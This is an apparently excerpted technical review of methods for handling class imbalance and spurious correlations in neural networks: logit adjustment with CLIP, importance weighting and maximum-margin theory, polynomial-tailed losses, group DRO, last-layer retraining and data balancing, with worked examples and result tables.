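Pretraining makes it more important to correct for class imbalance. Without any fine-tuning, CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, and it reaches 67.2% accuracy on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy reduces this to 43.3%, because the network learns from the training set that these classes are rare. Much of the benefit of logit adjustment comes from preserving what pretraining provided. Initialising the new classifier from CLIP's text descriptions also raises tail accuracy, from 64.4% with random initialisation to 73.4%.

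Fine-tuning every parameter undermines logit adjustment. Even with the adjustment, accuracy on the tail classes was 51.9%, which is worse than with no fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning, the features of new tail images no longer resembled those of the training images. Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, so subtracting the log of the class frequency cannot correct this mismatch.

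Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, tested which part of the network logit adjustment improves. They classified ImageNet-LT test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, which bypasses the final layer. Accuracy was 71.3% after training with cross-entropy and 71.4% after training with logit adjustment, so the features were equally good. Training the features with cross-entropy and only the classifier with logit adjustment gave 76.8%, against 77.1% for using logit adjustment throughout. The gain comes almost entirely from the last layer, as Kang and colleagues had assumed for networks trained from scratch.

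Imbalance in the pretraining data is harder to remove than imbalance in the fine-tuning data. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the classes in CLIP's pretraining data, so Chen and colleagues estimated how common each one was. After correction for imbalance in the fine-tuning set, accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 88.1% for the classes they judged most common in pretraining and 65.3% for the rarest. The gap between classes with many and few fine-tuning images was only six points. But the estimates come from the model's own predictions on labelled images, so a class that is hard to recognise may be mistaken for a rare one.

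These benchmarks may overstate how well the methods work. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that CLIP's training data already included many examples of the tail classes, so its scores do not show progress in learning from few examples. This objection matters less to a developer who wants a working classifier than to a researcher comparing algorithms, but it does mean the results may not hold for subjects that are scarce on the web.

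*SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on three medical image datasets and left the test sets at their natural class proportions.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy, cross-entropy | Overall accuracy, logit adjustment | Mean class accuracy, cross-entropy | Mean class accuracy, logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 79.9% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 39.7% | 19.7% | 11.1% | 20.8% |
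| Blood cells | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% |

On skin lesions, logit adjustment raises mean class accuracy by ten points and lowers overall accuracy by nine, which is probably worthwhile if the rare lesions are the dangerous ones. It is harder to justify on chest X-rays, where it halves overall accuracy. Accuracy there rises from zero to 11.3% on the rarest conditions and falls from 31.9% to 15.6% on the most common, so the model is too inaccurate to rely on with or without the adjustment. CLIP also did worse on these X-rays than a small network trained from scratch, which reached a mean class accuracy of 24.6% with the same adjustment. On blood cells, where the classes are easy to tell apart, the choice of loss makes little difference.

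The imbalance ratio alone does not predict how much a correction will help. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested three pretrained models that identify cell types from gene activity, on three datasets. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, training with plain cross-entropy gave an overall accuracy higher than the share of rare cells correctly identified. Reweighting helped most on a multiple sclerosis dataset, where the largest class had 603 times as many cells as the smallest, even though the pancreas dataset was the most imbalanced, with a ratio of 2,822.

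## Why reweighting fades in networks that fit every example

With unlimited data, inverse-frequency weights optimise balanced accuracy. But a large network that trains long enough to fit every example often reaches about the same solution as it would without the weights.

The statistical argument for weights is simple. Let $P_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of the training data and $P_{\text{use}}$ the one the model will meet in use. For any fixed model $h$,

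$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{use}}}\bigl[\ell(h(x),y)\bigr]$$

so the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, note that classical results showed the benefit specifically for parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. A straight line fitted to curved data has to miss some points, and the weights determine which. A network that can fit every point faces no such trade-off.

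### A thousand epochs of cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photographs from CIFAR-10. They varied the class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, trained for 1,000 epochs and tracked the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected this share. By the end, the share had no clear relationship to the weights, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for all weightings.

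The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label is a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

Byrd and Lipton found that the weights still had little effect after they flipped 5% of the labels in each class, since the network could fit the flipped labels too. This test addressed the objection that cats and dogs are distinct enough for the ideal classifier to be the same under any weights. In another test they discarded part of one class. The networks then predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not correct this.

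Three common training techniques had different effects:

| Technique | What it does | Did the weights still matter after long training? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters | Yes, partly |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the values inside the network | Yes, in a residual network; no once they removed it |
| Dropout | Sets a random half of the hidden units to zero at each step | No |

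The L2 and dropout results fit the explanation below. The batch normalisation result is still unexplained, because those networks also developed large parameters in the last layer.

### Why the weights drop out

For two classes, let an example's margin $m$ be the score of its correct class minus the score of the other. When $m$ is large, cross-entropy is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

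$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss further by increasing all the margins. The margins grow without limit, and a fixed shift of 4.6 becomes negligible.

As the parameters grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. For a linear classifier, gradient descent then converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights cannot change this solution, because a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the boundary. Discarding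 points can move it, which is why undersampling affected Byrd and Lipton's networks and weighting did not.

A two-dimensional example shows how slowly this happens. Put the common class at $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the rare class at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. By symmetry, the boundary is a vertical line. If the score for the rare class is $ax_1+b$, the line is at $x_1=-b/a$. Give the rare class a weight of 100, use the loss $e^{-m}$ averaged within each class, and train in very small steps from $a=b=0$. After training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate), the margin is $\log(1+2t)$ for the common class and $\log(1+200t)$ for the rare one. The boundary is at

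$$x_1=-\frac{\log(1+200t)-\log(1+2t)}{\log(1+200t)+\log(1+2t)}$$

| Training time | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 |
| 1,000 | −0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 |
| 1,000,000,000 | −0.10 |

Without weights, the boundary would stay at 0. Weighting initially pushes it far towards the common class, but it then slowly returns towards 0. Training accuracy is 100% in every row, so it does not reflect this movement.

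Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear classifiers on separable data, which some boundary classifies perfectly. Training converges to the same maximum-margin direction under any bounded positive weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, and the weights affect only the speed of convergence. Xu, Ye and Ruan also prove that the margin of neural networks approaches the same maximum whatever the weights, provided that the L2 penalty shrinks towards zero.

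Letting the weights change during training, as group DRO does, does not avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain why for squared loss in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every update is a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that reaches zero loss produces the same model. In the paper's experiment with a linear model trained on five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Extending the result to neural networks requires example weights that settle at positive values and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models.

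Networks can also have several maximum-margin solutions. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) points out that the example weights may then influence which one training reaches.

### Common classes first

The maximum-margin result describes the end of training, so it doesn't explain why weights help at the start. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

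During ordinary training, the loss on the rare digits rose at first. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other datasets, where training accuracy on the rare class mostly fell to 0% before recovering. The exceptions included data with well-separated classes. The choice of digits also mattered in the MNIST experiment. When the rare digits were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start.

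To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the network with a much simpler model. Each training example gets its own freely trainable feature vector, so the model doesn't use the images. The matrix of scores is $L=WH$, where $H$ holds the feature vectors and $W$ holds the last layer's weights. Training minimises the squared distance between $L$ and a matrix $Z$ of centred labels.

A singular value decomposition splits $Z$ into independent patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures its strength. Each pattern here is a distinction between classes. If training starts close to zero, the model learns each one at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. Suppose half the classes are common, with $R$ examples each, and the other half have one example each. At $R=10$, the relative learning times are:

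| Distinction | Singular value | Time, ERM | Time, square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between common classes | $\sqrt{R}=3.16$ | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}=2.35$ | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between rare classes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A network trained with ERM takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the distinction between rare classes as the one between common classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this factor. Under ERM, the gap between the first and last learning times, relative to the first, is $\sqrt{R}-1$, which grows without limit as the imbalance worsens. With these weights, it never exceeds $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$.

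Both objectives end at $L=Z$, since an example with no error contributes nothing to the loss whatever its weight.

The model correctly predicts the order in which the network learned to separate the digits in the MNIST experiment, but not the timing. It implies that separating common from rare digits should take about 1.3 times as long as telling the common ones apart, but the network took almost four times as long. In the model, the full inverse-frequency weights used on MNIST would overcorrect, and the rare classes would be told apart about three times sooner than the common ones. The theory also covers only training examples, so it cannot show when earlier learning improves accuracy on new images, although test accuracy on the rare digits did rise earlier in the experiment.

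Changing the optimiser can have a similar early effect without reweighting the examples. The Muon optimiser gives the patterns in each update roughly equal strength. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that this makes a network learn strong and weak patterns at more even rates on imbalanced data. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), the benefit for rare classes also appears early in training.

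### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

Early stopping ends training before the margins grow so large that the weights no longer matter. Wang and colleagues trained on 10 times as many cats as dogs and chose the epoch with the best weighted validation accuracy. This gave higher test accuracy than training the same weighted network until it fitted every example. However, the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops. In the two-dimensional example, the same weight of 100 puts the boundary at −0.66 or −0.23 depending on the stopping time. Choosing this time well requires enough validation examples of the rare class. For rare groups it can also require group labels, as in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which stopped every run according to worst-group validation accuracy.

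L2 regularisation also works because it limits the size of the parameters. For a fixed $a$ in the example, the best boundary is at $-2.3/a$, which is −0.46 when $a=5$ and −0.05 when $a=50$. The penalty therefore determines how far the class weights move the boundary. Dropout does not limit the parameters in this way, so it does not have this effect.

Zhai and colleagues prove for regression that a reweighted model stays close to unregularised ERM unless regularisation is strong enough to significantly worsen performance on the training data. Xu and colleagues add that strong regularisation also changes the margins, so restoring the effect of the weights does not necessarily improve accuracy on new data.

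### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues instead change how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. Their loss behaves like ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin $\beta$, and beyond it equals

$$\frac{1}{\bigl(m-(\beta-1)\bigr)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a large margin, the weighted loss is roughly $w/m = 1/(m/w)$. The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting a constant from it, so the weight still matters when all the margins grow together. In the two-dimensional example, the ratio of the rare class's margin to the common class's settles at the cube root of the weight. A weight of 100 moves the boundary to −0.65 permanently.

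The cube root also affects how large the weights should be. For two clusters in a space with far more dimensions than examples, Wang and colleagues prove that the weight should be about the cube of the imbalance ratio. With ten common examples for each rare one, that is 1,000 instead of 10. If the clusters are far enough apart, the test error with this weight approaches zero as the data and the number of dimensions grow. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one in eight when the imbalance is severe.

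The experiments used milder weights because larger ones made training unstable. The new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% on cats and dogs and on a small sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, when both networks fitted all the training data. Both tasks have only two classes, and the CelebA sample has only 33 images in its smallest group, so the results provide little evidence about large datasets with many classes. Cross-entropy with undersampling was also competitive.

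### Changing the margins instead of the weights

Adding a constant to a class's score during training, as logit adjustment does, has the same weakness as reweighting. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves that neither method changes the final direction of a linear classifier trained on separable data. Multiplying the score does change the direction. If the loss uses a third of the score for rare examples and the full score for common ones, a rare example needs three times the margin to reach the same loss. In the two-dimensional example, the boundary then settles at −0.5.

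But the multiplier does harm at the start of training, when all scores are zero. Using a third of the score then also cuts the gradient from rare examples to a third, which downweights them. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multipliers with added constants in their vector-scaling loss, so that the constants help early and the multipliers help later.

This loss is sensitive to its settings. When Wang and colleagues searched the published ranges, it reached only 58.6% accuracy on cats and dogs. A wider search added 10%, and the best settings resembled plain logit adjustment, which adds constants to the logits. This conflicts with what the theory suggests, because the networks had fitted every training example and added constants should already have been losing their effect. The runs were probably still far from the limit that the theorem describes.

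### Fine-tuning and retraining the last layer

Most practical training stops well before the limit. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, the class-balanced loss raised accuracy on the rarest ImageNet-LT classes by 20 points.

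Pretraining does not prevent the problem if fine-tuning continues long enough. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both upweighting and oversampling the smaller class eventually gave worst-group accuracy no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting the few rare-group examples in the smaller class, which training repeats or weights most heavily. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to reduce the damage.

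Undersampling held up better on CelebA but hurt results on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water backgrounds from about 184 to 56. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only some of the larger class, then oversampling the smaller class until the two were balanced.

The theory also does not apply when the model cannot separate the training data. Weights then still change the final solution, as Xu and colleagues prove for linear models. This often happens when a developer freezes a network and retrains only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights work in this case but should be larger than the class ratio. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the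 number of retraining examples. For squared loss and two bell-shaped clusters, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

With 20% rare examples and one feature for every five examples, this gives a weight of 7 instead of the usual 4. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, which is 0.4 here, no weight can equalise the errors. In this setting, weighting also gives lower error than undersampling, whereas Byrd and Lipton found the reverse for whole networks.

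The formula was useful but imprecise on real images. Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate how many features mattered, and found only two or three. With 20 retraining images, the larger weights gave higher worst-class accuracy than weighting by the class ratio, although on CIFAR-10 only one or two of those images belonged to the rare class.

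## Group DRO and training for known groups

Group DRO shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training example, such as "waterbird on land". The model does not take this label as input, so it isn't needed once the model is in use.

### From the worst mixture to the worst group

Let $\hat R_g(h)$ be the average training loss of model $h$ on group $g$, and let the weights $q_g$ describe a mixture of the groups, with $q_g \ge 0$ and $\sum_g q_g = 1$. The loss on the mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

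$$\sum_g q_g\,\hat R_g(h) \;\le\; \max_g \hat R_g(h)$$

Putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss makes the two sides equal. The worst mixture is therefore the worst group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_h \max_q \sum_g q_g\,\hat R_g(h) \;=\; \min_h \max_g \hat R_g(h)$$

This objective does not include group sizes, so even the 56 waterbirds on land determine its value whenever their average loss is the highest. Sagawa and colleagues prefer mixtures of named groups because a general neighbourhood of the training distribution can contain implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic.

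### Three updates by hand

Training on the worst group alone at each step is unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced changes the weights gradually. It measures the group losses and multiplies each weight by an exponential of the loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \hat R_g}}{\sum_{j} q_{j}\,e^{\eta_q \hat R_{j}}}$$

It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss:

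$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. In practice the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than under ERM.

In a model with a single parameter $\theta$, suppose a common group with 90% of the data has loss $\theta^2$, and a rare group with the other 10% has loss $(1-\theta)^2$. ERM gives $\theta = 0.1$. Suppose group DRO starts there with equal group weights and step sizes $\eta_q = 1$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.2$. The group losses at this point are 0.01 and 0.81, so the rare group's weight becomes $e^{0.81}/(e^{0.01}+e^{0.81}) = 0.69$. The slope of the weighted loss is then $2(0.1-0.69) = -1.18$, so the first update raises $\theta$ by 0.24.

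| Update | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | New weight of rare group | New $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The second update reaches the best value, 0.5, but the third overshoots it because the rare group still has most of the weight from its earlier losses. The common group now has the higher loss, so it regains weight. The parameter $\theta$ peaks at about 0.65, then settles at 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the average of $\theta$ over $T$ updates approaches the optimum with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

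The example also shows the price. The average loss over the training data rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs. Gender is the misleading attribute, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its 206,175 sentence pairs are grouped by label and by whether they contain negation words, and the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

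| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Both objectives had brought training accuracy to at least 99% on every group, so there was almost no training loss left for group DRO to reweight. Group DRO did beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds, although the paper describes it as failing on all three datasets.

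With stronger regularisation, ERM and group DRO again gave different results, because a network that cannot fit every image must misclassify some, and the objective affects which ones. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0. ERM's training accuracy on the worst group then fell, as described earlier, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping did.

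The gaps in the lower rows exaggerate the benefit, because few developers would choose an ERM model with 6.7% accuracy on one group. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately for worst-group accuracy on validation data, the gains over ERM were 11 points on MultiNLI, 28 on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 1.4, 3.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Even a regularised network can do much worse on new examples of a small group than on its training examples. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Group adjustments allow for this by adding a term that shrinks with group size:

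$$\min_h \max_g \Bigl\{\hat R_g(h) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Bigr\}$$

With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Training therefore gives the small group more weight until its loss is 0.23 below the large group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The developer has to choose $C$ using validation data with group labels, and at $C = 4$ the adjustment overcorrected on Waterbirds.

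### Sampling groups equally

A simpler option is to draw training examples from every group with equal probability. A waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as any one landbird on land, and the objective becomes the plain mean of the group losses. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) argue that such balancing is competitive with more elaborate methods. The separately tuned models of Sagawa and colleagues give it partial support:

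| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, equal sampling | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Equal sampling produces most of the gain on the image datasets but does worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rare group.

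That can happen in the one-parameter model if the rare group's loss is four times as steep, $4(1-\theta)^2$. Equal weights then give $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 for the common group and 0.16 for the rare one, so the common group now has the higher loss. Group DRO gives $\theta = 2/3$ and a loss of 0.44 for both. Fixed weights of two thirds for the common group and one third for the rare one would produce the same solution, but a developer could not work out those weights from the groups' sizes.

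### Is group DRO only reweighting?

In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove that at any local minimum of the group DRO objective, the loss on some weighted mixture of the groups has zero gradient. Otherwise, some direction would lower every group's loss at once, and the model would not be at a local minimum. When the loss is convex in the parameters, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so the group DRO solution is one of the minimisers of ERM on that mixture.

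For non-convex losses the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example of two groups with losses close to $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are 0.76. But their average has a local maximum there, so gradient descent on the average moves away from the group DRO solution. They suspect this seldom matters in very large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be flat in most directions, but say this needs more evidence.

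The equivalence doesn't make group DRO redundant, because a developer has to solve the group DRO problem to find the right weights. It does mean that the result depends on how the developer states the problem. Suppose one group consists of blurred photographs on which no model can get its loss below 0.6, while a model could reach 0.1 on the sharp ones. Plain group DRO gains nothing by reducing the loss on sharp photographs below 0.6. Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting a calibration term $r_g$ from each group's loss:

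$$\min_h \max_g \bigl\{\hat R_g(h) - r_g\bigr\}$$

A natural choice for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model trained on group $g$ alone can reach. The group adjustment has the same form, with $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$. If the best achievable result for a group is unacceptable, they advise finding out why instead of using DRO, for example by checking whether the group has too little data. In their example, a linear classifier trained with ERM is 97% accurate on the majority and 58% on the minority, while one trained with DRO is 83% and 82% accurate. Which is better depends on what the classifier is for.

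### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, applies classifier retraining to groups instead of classes. After training a network with ERM, the developer freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Only this set and the validation data need group labels.

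Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) compared versions of these methods in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 62.6% with ERM, 90.2% with DFR using retraining images from the original training set, and 90.6% with group DRO. Average accuracy was 97.0% with DFR and 92.7% with group DRO.

The frozen features must therefore already have contained enough information to classify the birds on either background. The ERM model had learned the relevant features, or retained them from pretraining, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

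This may not hold for every dataset. On CelebA, DFR reached 80.7% and group DRO 89.3%. On CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour misleads the model, DFR reached 59.8% and group DRO 73.1%. The features may be less complete on these datasets, but the choice of retraining images could also be responsible. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss on them, which leaves the last layer little to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images that the network did not train on.

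### When a group changes

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use, which is a strong assumption for a group with 56 images. Jo and colleagues modified three datasets to violate this assumption. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. In CMNIST, they rotated the rare group's test digits by 90 degrees.

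Their remedy guards against the worst small change to each example as well as the worst mixture of groups. Let $z(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer, and let $\ell(z, y)$ be the loss that this layer incurs on features $z$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Bigl[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z',y)\Bigr]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. At each step, the algorithm moves the features a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the weights and the network as group DRO does. The permitted distance is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

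| Worst-group accuracy | CMNIST, original | CMNIST, shifted | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 59.8% | 28.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Jo and colleagues | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Glasses alone lower group DRO's score by almost 30 points. The new method recovers 12 of those points and reduces average accuracy by about one point, but it still loses 18 points relative to the original test. Group DRO's apparent improvement on the shifted Waterbirds comes from label noise. The original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and with corrected labels group DRO scores 94.1% without the shift.

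In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) perturb the training examples instead of the features, with a penalty on the distance moved. They predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using six groups defined by race and income. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ERM, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method. DRO over a general neighbourhood of the training data, without groups, reached only 3%.

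The five-point gain over group DRO is less certain than the failure of the methods without groups. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of four to six points across the ten runs, and the 61% is the best result from eleven penalty settings. But every setting gave more than 58%, so the choice of penalty does not explain all of the gain.

### Eight examples in a group

Most of these experiments use validation sets with enough rare examples to choose settings reliably. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used validation sets with too few. For four of their five image tasks, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. They trained a small network from scratch with ERM, then applied each correction to it. The table gives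 worst-group accuracy with correct group labels.

| Task and misleading feature | Rare groups | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 2 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 2 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Blond hair; gender | 2 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 1 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
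| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 2 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Neither method is dependable at this scale. DFR worked best on the follicles, the fifth task, where the smallest group had 93 training images. On the other tasks, it retrained the last layer on 32 images from the original training set. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was little loss left to reduce. Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether the features were adequate.

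With two validation images per rare group, accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing when to stop training also depends largely on luck. On the watermark task, group DRO scored 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with estimated labels that were often wrong for the rare groups, and better labels cannot plausibly have caused the lower score.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images and labels them with a teacher model, performed best overall. It needs no group labels, but the teacher was trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

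Group labels are scarce and expensive. Someone has to identify the misleading attribute and then record it for every training example. Each additional yes-or-no attribute also doubles the number of groups, so two classes and ten such attributes make 2,048 groups. The 4,795 training images in Waterbirds would then average about two per group.

### Does the data need to be balanced?

Equal sampling and DFR treat equal group sizes as the target. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether other proportions work as well. They model an image as two noisy features, one tied to the label and one to an attribute such as the background. For any mix of the four groups, they calculate the best linear classifier and its accuracy on equally sized groups. The balanced mix gives 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the 117,649 mixes they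 tried give at least 91.8%.

Groups can differ in size without making the background predictive of the label. Suppose 40% of the images are waterbirds on land, 10% waterbirds on water, 40% landbirds on land and 10% landbirds on water. Land is four times as common as water for both kinds of bird, so the background does not help predict the label. The best classifier ignores it, as it would with 25% of the images in each group. This assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from few examples.

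Pan and colleagues also trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, including variants of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many unbalanced mixes did as well as the balanced one or better. Some of the better results are probably due to chance, given how many mixes they tried, but the matching results still show that exact balance isn't necessary.

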